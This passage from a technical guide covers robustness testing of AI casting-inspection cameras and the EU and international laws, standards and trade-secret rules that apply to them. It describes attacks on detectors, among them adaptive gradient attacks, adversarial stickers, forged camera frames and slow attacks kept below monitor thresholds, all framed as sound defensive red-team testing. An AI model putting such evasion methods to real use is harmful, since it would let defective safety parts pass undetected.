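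If the station fails this layer, the plant may not need a new model. Cao, Nghiem and colleagues (2026), in *Renormaly*, found that changed conditions mostly make a detector's reference pictures out of date, while its features can still separate good parts from bad. They measured the share of the loss that new reference pictures recover:

recovered share = (AUROC with new references − AUROC after the change) / (AUROC before the change − AUROC after the change)

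If a detector drops from 96% to 70% and new references bring it back to 95%, it has recovered 25 of the 26 points it lost, or 96% of the loss. In tests on RobustAD of nearest-neighbour detectors with four different feature networks, rebuilding the references from just 16 good pictures recovered a median of 93% to 99% of the loss, depending on the network.

New references work best when a change affects every picture in the same way, as a new lamp does. If the light flickers from one casting to the next, it can hide the difference between good and bad castings, and no set of references can restore that difference. New references also change the scores, so the engineers have to reset the threshold and repeat the test.

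### How many castings to test

If the true escape rate is p, the chance of seeing no escapes in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If none of 300 trials produces an escape, the upper bound on the escape rate is about 1%. With 60 trials the bound is about 5%, and with 3,000 it is 0.1%. The steel classifier of Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya was right on all 33 pictures it handled without human help, but their 95% confidence interval for its accuracy extends down to 89.4%.

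A rule that allows no escapes also fails many good stations. The table shows how many trials the plant needs to bound the escape rate at 1% if it allows a few escapes, and how often a station with a true escape rate of 0.1% would pass.

| Escapes allowed | Trials needed | Chance that the good station passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |
| 3 | 773 | 99% |

The plant must choose a row before it starts. If it tests 299 castings, sees one escape and then tests 174 more to reach the second row, the 95% confidence no longer holds. That confidence also applies to each bound separately, so with seven independent tests there could be a 30% chance (1 − 0.95⁷) that at least one bound is wrong. For 99% confidence in a 1% bound, the plant needs 459 trials without an escape.

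Many pictures of the same casting are not independent trials. If the plant photographs each of 20 castings 15 times, the effective number of trials is:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is 300, m is 15, and ρ is the correlation between results for the same casting. If ρ is 0.5, the 300 pictures provide as much information as about 38 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 8%.

If one bad casting in twenty has a critical crack, the line makes about 14 critically cracked castings a day, so collecting 300 takes three weeks. The plant needs castings that another method, such as X-ray, has found, or that engineers have cracked on purpose, because the reject bin holds only castings the station has already caught. Human labels can also be wrong. Baitieva and colleagues cite a study in which inspectors missed up to 25% of certain types of defect, so two methods should confirm that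 the "good" castings are good.

The engineers who tune the model shouldn't see the test castings. Baitieva and colleagues criticise researchers who check a model repeatedly on the test pictures during training and report only the best result, because this makes the model look better than it is.

These bounds apply only to the kind of trial the plant ran. In the earlier linear example, random noise hardly moved the score, while an attack of the same size cancelled out the crack's entire effect on it. A plant could try random noise on 300 cracked castings, see no escapes, and correctly conclude that such noise causes an escape less than 1% of the time. An attacker with the model's weights could still get all 300 accepted.

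### Which altered pictures count

A test picture is valid only if the correct answer is the same after the alteration. If an attack completely paints over the crack in a picture of a cracked casting, no model could find the crack, so the result doesn't measure the model's robustness. The attack is still real, because the casting is still cracked, but stopping it requires authenticated video. Similarly, if someone scratches a good casting deeply enough to ruin it, the station is right to reject it, and the result shouldn't count as a false reject.

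A fixed pixel budget doesn't guarantee that the altered image still shows the defect. Suppose a crack is 100 brightness steps darker than the metal around it. An attacker with a budget of 8 can brighten the crack by 8 steps and darken the metal by 8, which leaves a difference of 84, so the crack is still easy to see. But a hairline crack that is only 12 steps darker can disappear. The plant should report results for faint defects separately or test them with a smaller budget.

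Perales Gómez, Fernández Maimó and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating the Robustness of Anomaly Detectors to Adversarial Attacks*, address this problem for sensor readings from a simulated chemical plant. They give the example of an attacker who closes the valves of a water supply and alters the readings to avoid detection. If the alteration goes so far that it reopens the valves, the detector registers normal operation, but the attack no longer does harm. To find such cases, they train additional "support models" on the same data. They leave out any altered sample that all of these models classify as normal, on the assumption that it really is normal.

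This filter could be misleading for pictures because image models often share weaknesses. An altered picture that fools the target may fool all the support models too. The filter would then discard the most dangerous pictures and make the target look robust. It is safer to have a person compare the altered picture with the original, without knowing how the target classified it. For physical trials, an X-ray or dye test should confirm that the casting is still defective after someone has put a sticker on it or filled the crack.

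### Attacks that account for the defence

A weak attack can make a poor defence look good. Amos recommends randomly compressing, cropping or slightly blurring each picture before the model sees it, and says this greatly reduces the success of attacks that use gradients. But an attacker who knows about this step can average the gradient over many random versions of the picture. The test team should therefore have the defence's code and settings, and try to defeat it. Khan and Krawczyk's defence, described earlier, looked weaker once they attacked it this way.

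The team should try several attacks and count a casting as an escape if any of them succeeds. If three attacks each get 20% of the castings accepted, the combined escape rate could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, depending on whether they succeed on the same castings. The team should also repeat each attack from different random starting points, because an attack that succeeds on a casting in 30% of independent attempts will succeed at least once in five attempts 83% of the time.

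Some results are a sign that the attack isn't working properly:

- Random noise does as much damage as the attack.
- A bigger budget or more steps produce fewer escapes.
- The attack fails even when it may change every pixel as much as it likes, although it could then copy the picture of a good casting.
- The altered picture is identical to the original. Inspection software often switches off gradient calculation to save time, and the attack may then have no direction to follow.

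At the speed estimated earlier for PatchCore, running a 1,000-step attack on each of 300 castings takes about 43 hours per budget. The team can save time by first running a 20-step attack on every casting, then running the 1,000-step attack only on those the station still rejects.

To compare two versions of the model, the plant should attack both on the same castings and look at the castings where the results differ. Suppose the new version passes 12 castings that the old one rejected, and rejects 3 that the old one passed. If the versions were equally robust, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 3.5% of the time, so the new version is probably worse.

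A separate team should run the substitute attack using only what an outsider could get. The team buys castings, labels pictures through the normal interface, trains its own models and designs one altered picture for each bad casting. It must not check these pictures on the target first, because that would turn the test into a search. With at most 8 escapes in 300 trials, the upper bound on the escape rate is under 5%.

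The search test should use the known methods that need the fewest queries, because a method that typically needs 15,000 will almost always fail at a limit of 1,000, whatever the model. The team should run the searches once with the monitors off and once with them on, to see whether the model or the monitor is stopping the attack. It should also record how many queries each search takes, since a test limited to 1,000 queries doesn't show what an attack could achieve with 5,000.

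### Certified bounds

A certified bound is a proof that no alteration within a stated limit can change the model's decision about a particular image. Unlike a failed attack, it covers attacks nobody has thought of yet.

In the linear model described earlier, for example, changing every pixel by one step lowers the score by at most 50,176. If a cracked casting scores 100,000 above the threshold, no change of up to 1.99 steps per pixel can get it accepted. For a deep network, software can calculate such limits layer by layer. The limits get looser with every layer, so for large networks the certified range is often much smaller than the range of changes the model would withstand.

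The guarantee described earlier for AdvRAD, σ · Φ⁻¹(p) for noise of strength σ, suits larger networks. A test can only estimate p, the share of noisy copies that score above the threshold, from a sample of n copies. Even if all n score above it, the plant can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least 0.001^(1/n).

With 100 copies, that lower limit is 0.933, which gives a guarantee of 1.5σ. With 10,000 copies, the guarantee rises to 3.2σ, or 0.40 if σ is 0.125. For a greyscale picture of 224 by 224 pixels, that covers a change of less than half a brightness step per pixel. If each copy takes 0.17 seconds, running 10,000 copies takes 28 minutes per picture. The foundry could do this for its test castings but not on the line.

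Proving that a patch, such as a sticker, can't make the model miss a defect requires a different method. The software could make several copies of each picture and blank out a different area in each, so that at least one copy hides any sticker up to a certain size. The station would reject the casting if any copy scored above the threshold. A sticker then couldn't get a cracked casting accepted as long as the model found the crack in the copy that hides the sticker. But each extra copy adds a chance of rejecting a good casting. If 36 copies each had an independent 1% chance of a false reject, the station would reject about 30% of good castings.

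Certified bounds don't help when the model already passes a defective casting without an attack. Bounds on small pixel changes also don't cover a mark on the lens or a replaced frame.

### Trials on the line

The best time for physical trials is the factory acceptance test, when the buyer checks the station before paying for it, because the supplier then has a reason to fix what fails. Amos suggests printing a few known adversarial patterns, placing them on representative parts, and running the parts through the line while varying the light, camera angle, conveyor speed and part orientation. Amos also mentions field tests in which environmental conditions cut the success of patches by up to 64%, so a pattern that fails once may work under different lighting.

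With three settings for each of those four factors, there are 81 combinations. Running 60 bad castings through all of them produces 4,860 pictures, about four hours of production. For the upper bound, these count as only 60 trials because the same castings appear in every combination. The ten patterns should include some that the team has optimised for the station's own model, since a pattern made to fool a street camera probably won't hide a crack. The team should also shine a projector through any gaps in the enclosure.

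Test castings are dangerous if they get mixed up with production castings. Each should have a number engraved where the camera can't see it, and staff should count them before and after every run.

To test for replaced frames, the team connects a computer to the camera network and sends the forgeries described earlier, including old pictures with new frame numbers. If the station checks a cryptographic code, it should reject every forgery, and accepting even one would suggest a software mistake rather than bad luck. The team should also confirm that the station holds the casting when a check fails.

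The team should test the monitors on both ordinary production and staged attacks. Replaying 30 days of records shows how many false alarms the monitors raise, and those days should include a change of product, a cleaning and a lamp replacement. Some of the staged attacks should be slow and mixed in with normal pictures, since anyone who knows a monitor's threshold will try to stay below it. The team should run at least one attack without warning the shift and time how long staff take to hold the affected castings, because the line makes 200 castings in ten minutes.

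### Tools

Anomalib, an open-source library, includes PatchCore, other anomaly detectors and the usual measures. Baitieva and colleagues used it for their measures and have published their benchmark code, which a plant could adapt to calculate PG2 on its own castings. Pemula and colleagues have put the RobustAD images online.

MVTec, the company behind MVTec AD 2, provides the dataset's images, scripts for measuring speed and memory use, and a public server that scores results on a hidden part of the test set. The hidden answers make it harder to tune a detector to the test. The licence forbids commercial use, so a plant should ask MVTec before using the images to choose a product.

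The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library that IBM started, includes PGD, label-only attacks, printable patches and methods for copying models. Foolbox offers many of the same pixel attacks. AutoAttack combines four attacks that need little tuning, which makes it a good first check on a new defence.

Most of these attack tools are designed for classifiers. To use them on an anomaly detector with score S and threshold t, an engineer can use S − t as the score for "reject" and t − S as the score for "pass". AutoAttack needs a further change, because one of its standard loss functions requires at least three classes. None of these tools is specific to castings, so the plant has to supply the test pictures and check that they are valid.

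### When to test again

*Prior Availability in Industrial Visual Sim-to-Real* (2026), a review, warns that a method with good benchmark results may still fail after a change of lighting, camera placement or material. A plant can decide in advance which changes require a new test:

| Change | Layers to repeat |
|---|---|
| New lamp, lens, camera or belt | Ordinary variation, printed patterns and light |
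| New mould, alloy or product | Ordinary variation, white-box attack, monitors |
| New model, reference pictures or threshold | All except replaced frames |
| New picture size, processor or vision software | Ordinary variation, all three attacks on pixels |
| New network connection, or a new screen that shows scores | Search, replaced frames, monitors |
| A newly published attack, or an escape that nobody can explain | Every layer it could affect |

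Robustness testing should cover changes in image size. In tests by Baitieva and colleagues, increasing image size from 256 to 512 pixels raised PatchCore's average PG2 from 41% to 60% but lowered RD4AD's AUROC from 91% to 83%.

To catch gradual changes that nobody reports, the foundry can keep 30 reference castings, some good and some bad, and run them through the station every week. If their scores drift steadily in one direction, the lamp or camera is probably ageing, and the plant should repeat the first layer before the errors become noticeable. The reference castings need dry storage because rust would also change their scores.

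## Laws and standards for inspection models

Most plants can choose whether to run the tests described in the previous section. European Union law places its strictest requirements on vision systems that protect people, such as a camera that stops a robot when a worker comes near, and much lighter ones on cameras that only sort good parts from bad. None of the laws and standards described here sets a numerical pass mark for resistance to adversarial examples.

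### When the AI Act treats a model as high-risk

The EU's AI Act of 2024 reserves most of its technical requirements for "high-risk" systems. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, an AI system in a regulated product is high-risk if it is the product itself or a safety component of it, and if the product or component needs a third-party assessment.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. The definition excludes AI that a plant uses solely for "non-safety related aspects" of quality control, but still covers any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

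A model that detects stains on the foundry's brake calipers clearly falls under the exemption. A model that detects cracks in the load-bearing section is harder to classify, because a missed crack could cause a crash. The model probably isn't high-risk, since the camera is part of the inspection station, not the caliper, and a station that only sorts castings normally needs no third-party assessment. The wording leaves some doubt, so a foundry in this position should ask a lawyer.

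Some uses make a system high-risk whatever product it belongs to. The law firm William Fry lists employment and critical infrastructure among the areas covered. If the foundry used its inspection results to rate individual workers, the employment rules could apply to a camera that otherwise only sorts castings.

### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, a high-risk system must reach an "appropriate level" of all three and keep it throughout its life. The maker must:

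- state the system's accuracy, and how it was measured, in the instructions
- make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example with a backup
- protect it against outsiders who exploit its vulnerabilities to change its use, outputs or performance
- take measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data, adversarial examples and confidentiality attacks.

The article doesn't define "appropriate" or give a perturbation budget that a model must withstand. It doesn't name model extraction either, though "confidentiality attacks" probably includes it.

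*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) separates adversarial robustness from non-adversarial robustness, which often concerns shifts in the data. Article 15 of the Act also covers faults and attacks in separate paragraphs, so a maker needs evidence on both.

Makers can usually show compliance by following harmonised standards, which create a legal presumption that a product meets the requirements they cover. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had published only one such standard. IBF Solutions, which sells machine-safety software, identifies that standard as EN 18286:2026. Because it covers a company's quality management, makers still have no harmonised standard for testing robustness.

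### The Machinery Regulation

Article 15 will not apply directly to machinery, because the Digital Omnibus moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where only a few provisions apply. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from the French occupational risk body EUROGIP, gives a vision system that detects humans as an example of AI that affects safety. EUROGIP cautions that the effect of the change will depend on what the Commission writes.

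The Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It covers inspection stations with driven parts, such as a conveyor or a reject gate. Where the risks warrant it, control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties leading to a hazardous situation". The maker must also protect safety-critical software and data against corruption.

The Regulation also requires the machine to collect evidence of changes to its software. The log of interventions and safety-software versions must cover the five years after each upload. Software-based safety systems with "self-evolving behaviour" must also keep data on their safety decisions for a year.

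These rules mainly protect people near the machine. If an intruder makes the foundry's model pass a cracked caliper, nobody at the station is in danger, so the rule on malicious attempts probably doesn't apply. It would apply if the intruder could erase a worker from the image of a robot's safety zone and the maker could reasonably have foreseen the attack.

Machine-learning safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" must undergo third-party assessment, according to the legislation tracker Parltrack. It is unclear whether this includes models whose parameters stay fixed after training. The testing company Intertek says it may, but Intertek sells services in this field and so benefits from a broad reading. On a narrower reading, a fixed person detector would fall under the rules for ordinary devices that detect people, and its maker could do the assessment itself if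 it followed harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 covers most hardware and software that connects to a network or another device, including most smart cameras and inspection computers. It applies whether or not the product protects people, which probably makes it the most important of the three laws for ordinary inspection.

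Makers will have to control access to their products, protect the confidentiality and integrity of data and programs, and let users erase their data securely. They must also fix vulnerabilities for a support period, normally at least five years. These duties should make it harder to steal a model from a device, but they don't require the model to resist altered pictures.

The Act also bans the sale of products with known exploitable vulnerabilities, which it defines as those an adversary could effectively use under practical operating conditions. Small pixel changes defeat almost every inspection model, but a maker whose camera authenticates its video could argue that this weakness is not exploitable because outsiders have no practical way to change the pixels.

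A manufacturer that learns someone is exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours. This duty also covers products sold before the rest of the Act applies.

A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements can also count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the EU AI Act. Its maker still has to address accuracy and robustness separately.

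### Dates as of December 2026

The table gives the Cyber Resilience Act's dates as adopted in 2024, and the other dates as they stand after the Digital Omnibus.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, duty to report | 11 September 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk uses such as rating workers | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | 11 December 2027 |
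| AI Act, high-risk AI in products such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027 |
| New AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation | 2 August 2028 at the latest |

If a type of high-risk system is already on the market when the AI Act's rules start to apply, the Digital Omnibus exempts it from them until its design changes significantly. The maker can keep selling new units of the same model, so a plant could buy a system in 2029 that never had to meet Article 15.

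### Duties of the maker and the plant

| Law | Maker | Plant that uses the product |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Design, testing, documentation, Article 15 | Follow the instructions, provide human oversight, report problems, keep logs for at least six months, inform workers |
| Machinery Regulation | Risk assessment, protection against corruption, conformity assessment | No general duties as a user, but worker-protection law requires safe equipment |
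| Cyber Resilience Act | Secure design, updates, reports to authorities | None as a user |

The plant duties in the first row may never apply to a person detector built into a machine. The Digital Omnibus lists the AI Act articles that the Commission must carry over to machinery, and the article on users' duties isn't among them.

The Machinery Regulation also treats the foundry as the manufacturer if it builds a station for its own use or substantially modifies a machine it bought. A modification is substantial if the original maker didn't plan it, it affects safety by adding or increasing a risk, and it calls for new guards, protective devices or structural measures. Retraining the model that inspects castings would rarely meet this test, but replacing the person detector with a home-made one might. The Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, doesn't cover equipment that a plant builds for itself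 and never supplies to anyone else.

The EU's NIS2 Directive requires many medium-sized and large manufacturers, including makers of vehicle parts, to manage cyber risks and report significant incidents. These duties may apply to a foundry that makes brake calipers.

For ordinary inspection, the customer's contract could matter more than any of these laws. A car maker can write limits on missed defects and attack tests into its purchase terms, and the foundry that supplies it can demand the same from the company that builds its inspection station.

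### NIST and ISO/IEC documents on attacks and robustness

The 2025 edition of NIST's AI 100-2 is a voluntary guide to the types of attack on machine learning and the known defences. It sorts attacks on inspection models by whether they damage availability, integrity or privacy, with adversarial examples under integrity and model extraction under privacy. A plant can use it to look for gaps in its test plan and to agree on terminology with suppliers, but the guide contains no test procedure or pass mark.

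The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, gives an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2, a standard from 2023, explains how to use formal methods to prove properties such as stability. The certified bounds described in the previous section are proofs of stability within a chosen range.

Part 2 leaves the choice of range and property to the user. Two makers could follow it, with one proving stability for changes of half a brightness step and the other for changes of two steps. A buyer should therefore ask for the range, the number of pictures tested and the share of them for which the proof succeeded. A third part, on statistical methods, was still in preparation in 2025. The series is voluntary unless a contract or law makes it binding.

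### Industrial security standards and government guidance

The IEC 62443 series covers the security of industrial control systems, with separate parts for plants and their suppliers. Part 2-1 covers the plant's security programme, part 4-1 the supplier's development process, and part 4-2 the security features of components. Part 3-2 describes how to divide a factory network into zones according to risk. For example, a foundry could put its cameras in one zone and its office computers in another, and control every connection between them.

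The series' security levels run from 1, for protection against casual or accidental misuse, to 4, for protection against skilled attackers with extensive resources, but they don't measure a model's robustness. Part 3-3 requires systems to check the syntax and content of inputs that affect the process. An adversarial image could pass such a check because it has the right format and normal brightness values. A camera with a high security level can still run a model that fails when each pixel's brightness changes by two steps.

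IEC 62443 is also voluntary in itself, although customers often require it. Its access controls and network zones still help protect the image stream.

In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, Australia's cyber security centre and agencies from several other countries published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the systems that run physical equipment. It recommends that operators:

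- learn the risks of AI and train their staff
- check that AI suits the task
- set up governance and testing
- keep people in charge, with a safe fallback if the AI fails.

It also advises against letting language models make safety decisions. These are recommendations, and the agencies set no robustness threshold.

### What trade-secret law expects of an owner

Under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known or easy to obtain, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. US federal law has similar conditions.

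What is reasonable depends on the circumstances. For an inspection model, an owner would probably want to show that it:

- named the model file, the training pictures and the threshold as confidential
- limited access to people who needed it and had signed confidentiality agreements
- protected the model on its devices as described earlier, including when it sold or scrapped them.

Dated records of the steps a plant took to keep its model secret would help in a trade secret case. A plant that sold an old camera with an unencrypted model on it would have a much weaker case. The model's architecture alone may not qualify as a trade secret, since many plants use a published one.

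Copying a model through queries is legally harder to stop than theft of the model file. EU and US law generally allow people to study and test a product they have obtained lawfully, though in the EU this holds only if they have no valid legal duty to refrain. A rival who buys a second-hand camera and trains a substitute model on its outputs may therefore have done nothing unlawful. A machine builder can reduce this risk by leasing its cameras or requiring customers to erase the model before resale.

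A contract is especially important against the licensed customer described earlier, whose copying leaves nothing unusual in the query record. The licence should forbid reverse engineering and the use of the model's outputs to train another model. If the customer does either anyway, the builder can at least sue for breach of contract.

An American case suggests that large-scale querying can sometimes be unlawful even without such a clause. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), an appeals court considered a program that had collected millions of insurance quotes from a website. Anyone could get a single quote for free, but the court held that taking so many could still amount to misappropriating the database behind them. A model owner could make a similar argument about thousands of queries, though no court seems to have decided such a case for an inspection model.

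The owner also has to prove that the rival's model is a copy, using evidence such as the watermarks and fingerprints described earlier. If the claim succeeds in the EU, the court can bar the sale of goods that benefit significantly from the stolen secret, which could include the rival's cameras and perhaps even castings inspected with the copied model. An owner who suspects copying has limited time to sue. US federal law allows three years from when the owner discovered the theft or should have, and EU countries allow at most six.
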